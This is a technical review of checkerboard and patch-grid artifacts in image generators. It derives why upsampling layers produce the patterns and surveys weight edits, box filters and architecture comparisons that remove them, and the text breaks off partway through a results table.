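# Removing checkerboard artifacts from image generators by editing internal components, without retraining

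## Image generators, their visual defects, and what it means to edit one

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, usually together with a text prompt or a category label, into a picture. Its pictures can pass for photographs at normal size but show defects when enlarged, such as a fine checkerboard over a red coat, a coarser grid in a clear sky, a stain on a wall, or a hole where the wall should continue. Developers usually deal with these defects by redesigning and retraining the network. A smaller group of researchers instead looks for the internal components that produce the defect and changes only those, without retraining.

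### What the viewer sees

Defects that look related can have different causes, so an edit that removes one may do nothing for another. A *checkerboard artifact* is a regular pattern of lighter and darker pixels that repeats at an interval set by the factor by which the network raises resolution. If the last layer doubles width and height, the pattern repeats every two pixels. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, found it in a large fraction of the models of their day and noticed that it is strongest in vivid colours. They explain that a layer can produce the average colour from a learned constant alone, but bright red needs a large contribution from the enlarging operation, which brings with it any unevenness in that operation. A pattern that starts earlier in the network comes out coarser because each later doubling stretches it, for example from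 two pixels to four.

Some newer generators process an image as a set of square patches, which can produce a *patch grid*, a pattern whose period is the patch size. *PixelUMM* (2026), which describes a model for images and video, shows faint grid lines in a smooth sky and in the wall behind a pianist. The lines became more pronounced at a high guidance scale, a sampling setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. The literature does not consistently distinguish patch grids from checkerboard artifacts. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports checkerboard artifacts in a weather model, but the pattern it describes is a patch grid, because it occurs at the scale of the network's patches, which are four grid cells wide.

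Blobs and stains do not repeat at regular intervals. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) studied droplet-like marks in images from StyleGAN, a generator best known for its faces. The droplet appears inside the network from about 64×64 resolution onward, even when it isn't visible in the final image. They traced it to a normalisation step that rescales each internal grid of numbers separately, and removing that step eliminated the droplets. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) attributes the circular marks to activations that escalate selectively, which is at least compatible with the earlier finding. Neither explanation involves how the network raises resolution, so there is no reason to expect a corrected upsampling layer to remove a droplet.

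Other defects are errors in what the picture depicts, such as a hand with six fingers, rather than patterns in the pixels. *MagicMirror* (2025), a dataset of annotated mistakes by text-to-image models, sorts such errors into anatomy, attributes such as colour and proportion, and interactions between subjects.

Grids still appear in images from newer commercial systems. In *Mi-Ripple*, Chen, Xu and Wang (2026) passed images repeatedly through two editing services advertised as OpenAI image models and found two textures, a lattice with a repeatable period and a grain whose spacing varied from place to place. The lattice appeared in all 43 outputs from one service. It appeared in none of the other service's 20 outputs at 1280×720 pixels, but in all 6 at 1536×1024. The sample is small, and the researchers had no access to the models' weights. They also note that the frequency spectrum of a finished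 image cannot establish whether a lattice comes from the generator, from later resizing or from a watermark. Tracing a lattice to a specific component requires access to the network's internals.

### From numbers to pixels

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) has two parts during training: a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. After training, only the generator is needed. It turns a list of random numbers into a stack of small grids, then passes the stack through a series of layers until the grids reach image size. The stack at each layer, often several hundred grids deep, is the layer's *feature map*. Each grid is a *channel*, and the numbers in the grids are the layer's *activations*.

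Most of the layers are convolutions, which slide a small block of learned weights, the *kernel*, over their input and write a weighted sum at every position. To raise resolution, a designer can use a *transposed convolution*, in which each input point adds a weighted copy of the kernel to a larger output. Neighbouring copies may overlap unevenly. The alternative is *resize-convolution*, which interpolates the input and then applies an ordinary convolution. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) examined a GAN with 14 internal convolutional layers. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, while those from layer 10 onward matched materials, edges and colours. A fine checkerboard is more like an edge than an object, so the late layers are the first place to look for it.

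A *diffusion model*, by contrast, learns to remove noise that has been added to its training images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over a number of steps. Most large systems do this on a compressed version of the image, the *latent*, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels. In the setting of *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the latent is eight times smaller than the image on each side, so a 1024×1024 image has a 128×128 latent. The decoder has to enlarge each side by a factor of eight, the equivalent of three doublings.

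That decoder is usually convolutional, even where the rest of the system no longer is. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) calls it the last remaining convolutional component in state-of-the-art diffusion pipelines. This makes it the natural suspect when a latent diffusion model produces a checkerboard, but confirming that it is the cause requires intervening on it.

The rest of the system is now often a *diffusion transformer*, which cuts its input into square patches and maps each one to a list of numbers called a *token*. The tokens then exchange information through attention. In a latent model, the patches are pieces of the latent. A pixel-space model has no separate decoder. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how such a model cuts the image itself into non-overlapping patches and ends in a decoding head that maps the processed tokens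 to pixels.

JiT, short for Just Image Transformer, is the clearest case. It divides a 256×256 image into patches of 16×16 pixels, which gives 256 tokens. A final linear layer turns each token separately into the 768 numbers of its own patch (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colours), so only the earlier attention layers can make neighbouring patches agree at their borders. Lukovnikov, Müller and Fischer (2026) describe this in *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* and suspect that it is why JiT's images show subtle boundaries between patches. In a much larger text-to-image model, Jiang and colleagues saw a grid with the same kind of output layer and smoother transitions with a small convolutional one.

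Transformers can also have internal defects that viewers can't see directly. One is the *outlier token*, a patch representation with an abnormally large norm and little local image information. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* finds these tokens mostly in the intermediate layers. They may or may not cause visible defects in the image.

### Components, and how to tell which one is responsible

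A *unit* is one channel of a layer's feature map in a convolutional generator. In a GAN that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues found a unit in layer 4 that had high activations wherever there were trees, whatever they looked like. They measured such matches with intersection over union, which is the area where the unit's activation is high and a separate segmentation model also marks a tree, divided by the area where at least one of these is true.

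*Ablation* means setting a component's activation to zero, or damping it, to see what changes in the output. The generated image is x = f(r_U, r_rest), where r_U holds the activations of the chosen units U, r_rest holds the layer's other activations, and f is the remainder of the network. The ablated image is f(0, r_rest). As Bau and colleagues switched off more tree units, the trees thinned out but the churches remained. They also forced units on by setting them to a constant k, and defined the *average causal effect* of U on trees as the average amount of tree in f(k, r_rest) minus the average amount in f(0, r_rest).

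The overlap score measures correlation, while the causal effect measures causation, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a generator of living rooms tends to leave a stain on the wall. A unit that responds to walls will be active at the stain but may have no part in making it. For a checkerboard, the overlap score is close to useless, because the pattern can cover the whole picture, and every active unit then overlaps it somewhere. Finding out whether a unit causes a defect requires changing the unit and checking whether the defect disappears. Removing the wall would also remove the stain, so a unit can be called the stain's cause only if the rest of the picture survives the edit.

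Ablation is also imprecise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that zeroing one disturbs everything it carried. *Activation patching* is more selective. It replaces a component's activation in one run with its value from another run of the same network. For instance, one could generate a house with the prompt "a red door", save the activations, then run "a blue door" from the same starting noise and overwrite one component's activation with its saved value. If the door comes out red and the house is otherwise unchanged, that component carries the door's colour.

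The direction in which activations are copied between runs determines what the test shows. Heimersheim and Nanda, whose examples are all text, show that copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they suffice to restore the good behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Suppose either of two layers can produce a grid by itself. Putting clean activations into one layer of a defective run leaves the grid in place, so that layer seems not to cause it, but putting corrupted activations into the same layer of a clean run makes the grid appear. If a network produces a checkerboard on every image, there is no fully clean run to copy from.

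Researchers use patching largely to find *circuits*, small sets of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest set that would produce it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that most methods for discovering circuits build on activation patching. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea of circuits to a 2020 research programme that treated vision networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms.

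A single unit often doesn't fully explain how a generator draws an object. When Bau and colleagues activated door units on a building in a church scene, a door appeared in a size and style that suited the building. The same intervention in the sky or on a tree produced no door, because something in the later layers suppressed the signal. The circuit for doors would have to include this mechanism, which they did not identify. Later layers could also undo or reshape an edit meant to remove a defect.

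### Measuring an edit

Researchers need to know whether an edit improved the pictures overall, and most of them report the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). They pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image classifier, and summarise each set of internal features by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

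and lower is better. It describes a set of images, never a single one. For a sense of scale, Karras and colleagues brought it down from 4.40 to 2.84 on faces with their redesigned StyleGAN, though they also show generators with identical FID and markedly different quality.

The other common measure is a *human preference test*, in which people see the original and the edited image and choose the more realistic one. If the edit makes no visible difference, they should choose the edited version about half the time. Bau and colleagues collected 20,000 such judgements online, on 1,000 images per method, and included images with randomly chosen units switched off as a control. Human judgements are still hard to replace with automatic scores. *Banana100* (2026) collects 28,000 images degraded by repeated editing with Google's Nano Banana Pro, and none of 21 popular automatic quality scores consistently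 rated the heavily degraded images below the clean ones.

### What "without retraining" admits

Three kinds of change count as edits here. The first alters activations while the network runs, by ablation, damping or patching. The second rewrites weights in closed form, using a formula to compute the new weights from the old, with no further training on images. These two can overlap. When the layer after a unit is a plain convolution, setting the weights it applies to that unit's output to zero has the same effect as permanently ablating the unit. The third changes the sampling procedure, which a diffusion model uses to turn noise into an image.

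A change of the last sort can shift FID considerably without training or any change to the weights. JiT's sampler divides by 1 − t, where t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the finished picture, and its code keeps the divisor at 0.05 or above. With the default 50 steps, the final image is therefore 60% the previous, slightly noisy state and 40% the model's clean prediction. Lukovnikov and colleagues removed the lower bound during sampling only. FID for the larger of the two models they tested rose from 2.39 to 4.45, and adding random noise to the finished pictures brought it down to 2.72. The experiment concerns overall image scores and has no bearing on patch grids.

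Editing a generator here means changing its internal components without retraining it. This excludes fine-tuning and new architectures trained from scratch, and with them some of the most effective remedies. The redesigned StyleGAN was a new network with new training. Lukovnikov and colleagues add convolutional layers to a finished JiT so that neighbouring patches can exchange information, then fine-tune the whole model. Chen and colleagues filter the finished image by removing isolated peaks from its frequency spectrum, which needs no training but does not count as editing because it changes no internal component. A separately trained helper, such as a classifier that spots defects, is acceptable as long as the generator keeps its weights.

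Cost is the obvious reason to edit a model instead of retraining it. *Z-Image* (Alibaba's Z-Image Team, 2025) reports that the image model's full training took 314,000 GPU hours, or about $628,000, and presents this as cheap for a leading model. The realistic alternative to editing is often fine-tuning, though, and all of Z-Image's post-training accounted for only $48,000 of that total. But fine-tuning also requires suitable data. The team released the model's weights, but its training data includes large internal collections of copyrighted material, so an outsider who finds a defect can work on the network but doesn't have the images used to train it.

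The other reason is that an edit can test a claim about what causes the grid. If a certain component produces it, changing only that component should remove the grid and preserve the picture. Retraining cannot test this cleanly because it can change every weight at once, so the grid might disappear for an unrelated reason. Barez and colleagues report calls for research on network internals to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims. An edit to a fixed network allows for both, since anyone with the same weights can repeat it and check whether the grid disappears from the wall.

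## Why upsampling produces a checkerboard, and which weight edits cancel it

Unlike stains or extra fingers, a checkerboard in the strict sense has a cause that can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic. A calculation on a single upsampling layer shows when the pattern appears, how much each channel contributes to it, and which new weights remove it. Most of the published tests use super-resolution networks, which enlarge a small photograph, and few use image generators, but both have the same kinds of upsampling layers.

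### Phase sums

A single row of pixels is enough to see the mechanism. Let x be the input, w the kernel, and s the stride, which is the factor by which the layer raises resolution. In a transposed convolution, the kernel copy from input point x[m] starts at output position s·m, so the output at position n is

y[n] = Σₘ x[m] · w[n − s·m].

Suppose the input has the same value c everywhere, as it roughly does where the picture shows a clear sky. Then c comes out of the sum and only kernel weights remain:

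y[n] = c · P(r), with P(r) = w[r] + w[r + s] + w[r + 2s] + …

Here r, the *phase* of the pixel, is the remainder when n is divided by s. P(r), the *phase sum*, is the total of the weights that reach pixels at that phase. At stride 2, P(0) is the sum of the even-numbered weights and P(1) is the sum of the odd-numbered ones, counting from zero. Some copies are missing near the borders, but elsewhere the output is flat exactly when all the phase sums are equal. If they differ, the output repeats every s pixels, which is the period of the checkerboard.

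At stride 2, a kernel of three weights, all equal to 1, turns a constant input of 1 into 2, 1, 2, 1, because the even-numbered weights (counting from 0) sum to 2 and the single odd-numbered weight is 1. Half the pixels receive two contributions and half receive one. This is called *uneven overlap*. In two dimensions the row and column counts multiply, so each 2×2 block has one pixel with four contributions, two with two and one with one. According to *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, overlap is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the kernel size.

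A kernel of four weights at stride 2 satisfies that rule, so every pixel in the row receives two contributions. If all four weights are equal, the output is flat, but nothing in training keeps them equal. A kernel of (1, 0.8, 1, 0.8) has even overlap, yet its phase sums are 2 and 1.6. *More complex encoder is not all you need* (2023) describes the two-dimensional case, where a transposed convolution at stride 2 splits into four separate 2×2 kernels. Each kernel produces a quarter of the output pixels, so nothing directly relates a pixel to its neighbour.

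*Sub-pixel convolution*, or PixelShuffle, makes this separation explicit by computing s² small images at the low resolution and interleaving their pixels to form the large one. *Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution* (Aitken, Ledig and colleagues, 2017) treats it as a form of transposed convolution that rules out uneven overlap, but still finds checkerboards in it. *Fourier-Guided Attention Upsampling for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) compares upsampling layers inside one super-resolution network, keeping the training and the rest of the network the same, and reports artifacts from both transposed and sub-pixel convolution.

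That paper attributes the pattern to spectral aliasing, which is the same condition in signal-processing terms. A stride-2 transposed convolution is equivalent to inserting a zero after every input point and then applying the kernel as an ordinary filter. The inserted zeros turn a constant input c into c, 0, c, 0, which is the sum of a flat signal of c/2 and one that alternates between +c/2 and −c/2. The kernel multiplies the flat part by P(0) + P(1) and the alternating part by P(0) − P(1), so equal phase sums cancel the alternation and leave the flat part.

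### How much each channel adds

A real layer has many input channels, each with its own kernel, and adds a learned constant b, the *bias*. If channel i has the constant activation aᵢ, then

output at phase r = b + Σᵢ aᵢ · Pᵢ(r).

Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2019), in *Checkerboard artifacts free convolutional neural networks*, arrive at this expression by following a constant image through two convolutional layers and into an upsampling layer. At stride 2, subtracting one phase from the other gives the size of the pattern:

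output at phase 0 − output at phase 1 = Σᵢ aᵢ · (Pᵢ(0) − Pᵢ(1)).

The bias drops out, and each remaining term belongs to one channel. So for a locally constant input, we can use the weights and activations to calculate exactly how much each channel contributes to this layer's checkerboard, without switching anything off. The input only has to be constant across the points that affect a given output pixel. With three or four weights per row at stride 2, there are at most two neighbouring points along each axis. In two dimensions there are four phases instead of two, and a channel's contribution at each phase is its activation times the amount by which that phase sum exceeds the channel's average phase sum.

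The terms can have opposite signs and cancel. Suppose one channel has a phase-sum difference of +1 and another has −1. If both activations are 2, the output is flat, but if one rises to 3, a checkerboard appears. Ablating either channel in the flat case would also create a checkerboard. The output is flat for all combinations of activations if and only if the phase sums are equal within every channel.

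Sub-pixel convolution needs a second condition because it can have a separate bias for each phase. Suppose the phase sums are 2 and 1 and the biases are 0 and 1. An input of 1 gives 2 in both phases, but an input of 2 gives 4 and 3. Sugawara and colleagues therefore require equal biases as well as equal phase sums. In their super-resolution tests, sub-pixel networks that met only the older condition on the filters still produced checkerboards.

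### Two channels, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A layer has stride 2, no bias and two input channels. Channel A has activation 1 and kernel (1, 1, 1). Channel B has activation 2 and kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5).

A has activation 1 and phase sums 2 and 1, so it contributes 2, 1, 2, 1. B has activation 2 and phase sums 1 and 1, so it contributes 2 at every position. Together they give 4, 3, 4, 3. The alternation comes entirely from A, although B supplies more of the brightness.

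Ablating A leaves every pixel at 2, which removes the checkerboard but also lowers the average brightness by 43%, from 3.5 to 2. Ablating B by mistake would leave 2, 1, 2, 1. Neighbouring pixels would still differ by 1, but against a darker background, so the pattern would probably be easier to see than before.

The alternative is to keep A and change its kernel to (0.75, 1.5, 0.75). Both phase sums are now 1.5, and the layer's output is a flat 3.5, the same as the old average. The new weights come from a formula that works for any kernel and stride:

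w′[k] = w[k] − (P(r) − P̄) / N(r),

where r is the phase of weight k, P̄ is the average of the phase sums, and N(r) is the number of weights at that phase. The formula spreads each phase's surplus or deficit evenly over its weights. Among all the changes that make the phase sums equal and keep their average, it has the smallest total squared change in the weights. It is therefore an edit in closed form.

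However, the correction can also change details that aren't part of the checkerboard. If A is active at only a single point, the old kernel draws three equally bright pixels, while the new one draws a centre twice as bright as its sides. The total brightness is the same, but a small highlight or a strand of hair would look different. Unequal phase sums may also be useful in some layers. If a channel represents coarse cloth, alternating light and dark pixels may be a fair rendering of the weave, and the correction would remove them along with the defect. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* makes a related point about training, that avoiding the pattern completely restricts the possible filters and somewhat reduces the model's capacity.

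None of the papers by Sugawara, Kinoshita, Aitken and their co-authors tests this correction. They propose other ways to meet the same condition, one of which works on an already trained network.

### Filtering the output of a trained layer

If the output of a layer alternates between 4 and 3, averaging each pixel with its neighbour gives 3.5 everywhere, because every pair contains one of each. For any stride s, averaging over s pixels has the same effect. This averaging window is a *box filter*, which signal-processing engineers call a *zero-order hold*. Sugawara and colleagues propose placing one directly after the upsampling layer.

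The remedy uses a result from older work on multirate filters. A one-dimensional kernel has equal phase sums exactly when it is the convolution of a box of s equal weights with another kernel. B's kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5) qualifies because it is (1, 1) convolved with (0.5, 0.5), but A's original kernel (1, 1, 1) has no such factor. The result also explains why resize-convolution works. Inserting zeros and then applying a box of s ones repeats each pixel s times, which is nearest-neighbour enlargement. A transposed convolution with equal phase sums is therefore a nearest-neighbour resize-convolution.

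In two dimensions the box is a square, and the factor condition becomes stricter than is needed to avoid a checkerboard on a constant input. A 4×4 kernel at stride 2 has 16 weights. Equal phase sums impose three constraints and leave 13 of them free, whereas requiring a 2×2 box factor leaves only nine free numbers. The stricter condition also prevents left-to-right alternation in a sky that brightens only from top to bottom, which equal phase sums alone do not ensure.

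The closest thing to a published test of the edit is in *Avoiding checkerboard artifact in convolutional neural networks including upsampling layers*, a Japanese technical report by Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya. The report treats an already trained network and a newly trained one as separate cases. For the already trained network, the researchers add the box filter, scaled to preserve average brightness, and change nothing else. They say the output is unlikely to be optimal because the existing weights were learned without the filter.

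They tried this on super-resolution networks and show one test image enlarged threefold. The transposed convolution had a kernel six weights wide at stride 3, so its overlap was even, but it still produced a checkerboard. Adding the filter removed the checkerboard. They also compared each result with the original photograph using two measures. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) is measured in decibels and falls as the squared error per pixel grows. *Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and reaches 1 for identical pictures.

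| Upsampling layer | Original network | Filter added, no retraining | Trained with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution | 25.50 dB, SSIM 0.8887 | 24.78 dB, SSIM 0.9001 | 25.84 dB, SSIM 0.9142 |
| Sub-pixel convolution | 25.96 dB, SSIM 0.9127 | 25.02 dB, SSIM 0.9098 | 25.91 dB, SSIM 0.9148 |

For the transposed convolution, the edit raised structural similarity but also increased the squared error by about 18%. For sub-pixel convolution, structural similarity fell and the squared error rose by about 24%. The likely reason is blur, since the filter averages real detail together with the checkerboard. Training with the filter in place recovered most or all of the loss. These results come from one image in a super-resolution task, where the output can be compared with an original. A generator's picture has no original, and these results don't show whether a little blur would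 matter less there or bother viewers more.

Later papers by the same group support the general finding. In *Super-Resolution using Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2018) tested fourfold enlargement with two training objectives. They report that adding the filter to a network trained without it removes the pattern, and that networks trained with the filter give better pictures. In their timings on an ordinary processor, a 128×128 input took 0.024 seconds with plain transposed convolution, 0.035 seconds with a separate filter added, and 0.299 seconds with resize-convolution.

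With a transposed convolution, the added filter doesn't have to be a separate layer at all. Filtering the output with a box gives the same result as convolving every kernel with that box beforehand, so the edit amounts to another closed-form rewriting of the weights. Applied to the two-channel example, it also gives a flat 3.5. The differences show up in how the layer draws a single active point, here with activation 1:

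| Edit | Constant input | Single point in A | Single point in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| A ablated | 2, 2, 2, 2 | nothing | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| A's kernel corrected | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Box filter on the output | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 |

The box filter blurs B, even though B didn't contribute to the checkerboard. Correcting the phase sums channel by channel leaves B unchanged, because the formula doesn't alter a kernel whose phase sums are already equal. In theory, the correction is therefore more selective, but only the box filter has experimental support.

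### Remedies that come before training

The other remedies show that the condition matters in practice, but they change the network before training rather than editing a finished model.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya trained super-resolution networks with and without the box filter, using a *perceptual loss*. This loss compares pictures by the internal features of an image classifier and tends to produce sharper images with more checkerboards. On a standard set of test photographs, the network with a plain transposed convolution averaged 22.06 dB. Putting the filter after the layer raised this to 28.99 dB, and building it into the kernels raised it to 29.33 dB, close to the 29.26 dB of resize-convolution. These gains are far larger than any change in the Japanese report, where the objective was squared error and the original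 networks had less checkerboarding to remove. But each figure comes from a separately trained network, so we can't attribute the whole difference of about seven decibels to removing the pattern.

Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, generalise the box filter by convolving it with itself d times, and call d the *order of smoothness*. At stride 2 this gives (1, 1) for d = 0, (1, 2, 1) for d = 1 and (1, 3, 3, 1) for d = 2, before any scaling. The filters stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. Kinoshita and Kiya consider this necessary because an optimisation algorithm is unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly.

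Smoothing beyond d = 0 extends the protection from flat areas to gradual changes in brightness, but adds blur. For example, at stride 2, a kernel of (1, 1) turns the steadily rising input 0, 1, 2, 3 into a staircase that begins 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, even though the kernel's phase sums are equal. With a kernel of (0.5, 1, 0.5), the d = 1 filter scaled by a half, the output rises by 0.5 at every pixel.

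Kinoshita and Kiya applied their fixed layers to GANs. They trained on 202,599 photographs of faces at 64×64 pixels, using a generator with six transposed convolutions, all with 4×4 kernels at stride 2. Without the layers, the GAN produced the pattern even though its kernels overlapped evenly, which agrees with the calculation. The layers suppressed the pattern, and the researchers found the pictures sharper and clearer at d = 1 and d = 2. They judged this by eye from example images and report no FID. They also put the layers into the discriminator, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the filters did inside the generator. This is the only one of these tests to involve an image generator, and the researchers did not edit a trained one.

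Aitken and colleagues change the starting weights instead. A sub-pixel layer has a separate set of weights for each phase, and the usual procedure fills each set with independent random numbers. The layer then computes neighbouring output pixels from the same input with unrelated weights, so the network produces a checkerboard even before training. They draw one set at random and copy it to every phase. The phase sums then start out equal, and the layer initially behaves like a convolution followed by nearest-neighbour enlargement.

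Aitken and colleagues trained super-resolution networks for eight million updates, which took about a week on one GPU. Initializing every phase with the same weights led to lower test error than either ordinary random initialization or resize-convolution with the same amount of computation. But it guarantees output without a checkerboard only at the start of training, and by the end the kernels from all three methods looked similar. Copying one phase's weights over the others in a trained layer, which Aitken and colleagues do not propose, would restore the guarantee. It would also discard everything the layer had learned about how neighbouring pixels should differ, making the output blocky.

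### Where the derivation stops

The attribution is exact only for a constant input. Sugawara and colleagues note that with other inputs the output may still vary between phases even when their conditions hold. On a steady ramp, for example, the output of the box-filtered version of channel A rises alternately by 0.5 and 1, so a smooth sky could keep a faint trace of the pattern. The output of the corrected kernel (0.75, 1.5, 0.75) rises by 0.75 each time, but only because the kernel's two outer weights happen to be equal. In busy areas such as foliage or hair, the activations change from point to point, and the phase sums predict little of what a viewer will see.

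Nonlinear steps also limit these edits. Most generators follow each upsampling layer with a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A flat signal stays flat through it, so an edit that equalises the phases still works, but it no longer preserves the average. For example, if the two-channel layer has a bias of −3.5, its original output is 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, with an average of 0.25. The corrected layer outputs zero throughout. The result after ReLU is therefore darker, even though the edit kept the mean before ReLU the same, and later layers receive an input they did not receive in training.

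Later layers can also change the checkerboard before it reaches the final image. An ordinary convolution with weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) removes any two-pixel alternation, because it gives each pixel the same weight as its two neighbors combined. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* reports that convolutions at the end of a network often damp the pattern but can let some of it through, and that stacked transposed convolutions more often compound their artifacts than cancel them. A channel may therefore contribute heavily to the checkerboard in one layer's output and hardly at all to the final image. In networks that sum several branches, opposite patterns can also cancel, so correcting one branch would expose the pattern in the other. For these reasons, the formula only narrows down which channels to test by intervention.

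The calculation also takes the weights as given and doesn't explain how training produced them. Part of the explanation may lie outside the generator. When a network contains convolutions that reduce resolution, as a GAN's discriminator usually does, backpropagation through them is a transposed convolution. Kinoshita and Kiya show in *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (2020) that this can also produce a checkerboard, which they distinguish from the one an upsampling layer creates directly in the image. Aitken and colleagues, who trained only with squared error, leave open how much the training objective contributes. Editing the phase sums changes the upsampling layer in either case, but distinguishing the two origins requires comparing networks that differ in only one of them.

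## Which component is to blame: comparisons of networks built or trained differently

To find out whether checkerboard artifacts come from the upsampling layers or from training, researchers train networks that differ in only one respect and compare their outputs. Most of these comparisons use GANs, and some recent ones use the autoencoders inside latent diffusion models.

### Swapping the upsampling layers

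Later work builds on a comparison in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, for which Odena, Dumoulin and Olah trained GANs whose generators increased resolution in different ways. With transposed convolutions in the last two layers and resize-convolutions elsewhere, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. (The article calls these "frequency" 2 and 4, but the numbers are periods.) With a transposed convolution in the last layer only, the two-pixel pattern remained and the four-pixel one disappeared. With resize-convolutions throughout, there was no pattern.

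The match between layer and period is the most convincing evidence here. Each later doubling stretches a pattern, so replacing the second-to-last layer should remove only the four-pixel pattern, and it did. If resize-convolution had simply improved training, there would be no reason for only that pattern to disappear.

The patterns were also visible before training, when the generators' weights were random, but the generator with only resize-convolutions again had none. So adversarial training isn't needed to produce a checkerboard. Training could have removed it, since a network can learn equal phase sums, but in these networks it didn't. Style-transfer networks, which repaint a photograph in the style of another picture and are not GANs, also produced heavy checkerboards with transposed convolution and none with resize-convolution.

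All of this evidence consists of pictures. The article reports no FID, no measure of how strong the patterns were and no count of the networks trained, so the size and reliability of the effect are unknown. Nearest-neighbour interpolation worked best as a replacement, while bilinear interpolation, which blends adjacent values, caused problems. The article suggests the training settings may have been to blame, since they had been tuned for transposed convolution.

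### Patterns that come from the discriminator

A generator learns from the discriminator's *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each pixel would alter the discriminator's output. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example of how this gradient can acquire a pattern of its own. It applies a 2×2 kernel, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, to a 16×16 image in which every pixel is 1. At stride 2 the kernel moves two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, and that weight is the gradient of the summed output at that pixel. In every 2×2 block, the gradient is therefore +1 at three pixels and −1 at the fourth, which creates a pattern that repeats every two pixels even though the image is uniform.

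Such gradients push the generator differently at different pixel positions, for reasons unrelated to the picture. Odena and his co-authors tested whether this matters, using a generator they describe as biased neither for nor against checkerboards. The generator's pictures had strong two-pixel patterns when the first layer of the discriminator was a stride-2 convolution, but very mild ones when it was an ordinary convolution. The evidence is again pictures, and they say only that the effect occurs "in some cases".

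Gradients can produce patterns even without a generator. DeepDream, a program that alters a photograph to activate a classifier's internal units more strongly, produced severe artifacts when it applied the classifier at a fixed position, and weaker ones when it shifted the position at every step. Some were checkerboards. The article attributes other, less regular artifacts to max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small block and therefore sends gradient to only one of its pixels. *HQ-VAE* (2024) suggests that max pooling may also explain the artifacts that appeared when its image model was trained with a perceptual loss. Padding and trimming the images before computing the loss reduced these artifacts.

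*PixSDS* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment that adjusted an image's pixels using only the encoder of a latent diffusion model, the part that compresses images into latents. The image developed structured noise, although the decoded latent stayed clean. The paper does not call this noise a checkerboard, but the result shows that regular defects can come from sources other than an upsampling generator.

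### Changing only the last upsampling step

Later studies replaced inspection by eye with the *frequency spectrum*, which shows how much power each of the waves making up a picture has. The wave with the highest frequency alternates from one pixel to the next. According to *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019), power in real photographs keeps falling towards the highest frequencies, while in generated images it stays roughly constant. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) traces the excess to the zeros that transposed convolution inserts, which copy the small image's spectrum into the high-frequency part of the large image's spectrum.

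In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) tested upsampling in isolation, using a small autoencoder that halves an image's size and then restores it with a single upsampling unit. Transposed convolution added too much high-frequency power, while interpolation followed by a convolution left too little, which blurred the image. They then added a term to the training objective that penalized errors in the spectrum. Even with this penalty, one or three 3×3 convolutions could not correct the error, but three 5×5 convolutions greatly reduced it. They therefore changed both the objective and the final layers in their GANs.

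That leaves open which of the two changes was responsible. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) trained 13 versions of each of three GANs on faces at 128×128 pixels. The GANs had the same architecture but different training losses, and within each GAN only the last upsampling step varied. All 15 networks that inserted zeros, including the three originals with transposed convolution, had excess power at the highest frequencies. Using larger kernels or adding convolutions after the zeros did not prevent this. Of the 24 networks that used nearest-neighbour or bilinear interpolation, 22 did not have the excess.

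The researchers judged the spectra by eye and also ran a detector that recognises generated images by their high frequencies. They trained it on images from the original GANs and tested it on images from the altered ones. The table gives results for the versions with one 5×5 convolution after the upsampling, with the GANs in the order DCGAN, LSGAN, WGAN-GP.

| Last upsampling step | Pictures detected | FID |
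|---|---|---|
| Original transposed convolution | (used to train the detector) | 88.6, 73.3, 60.6 |
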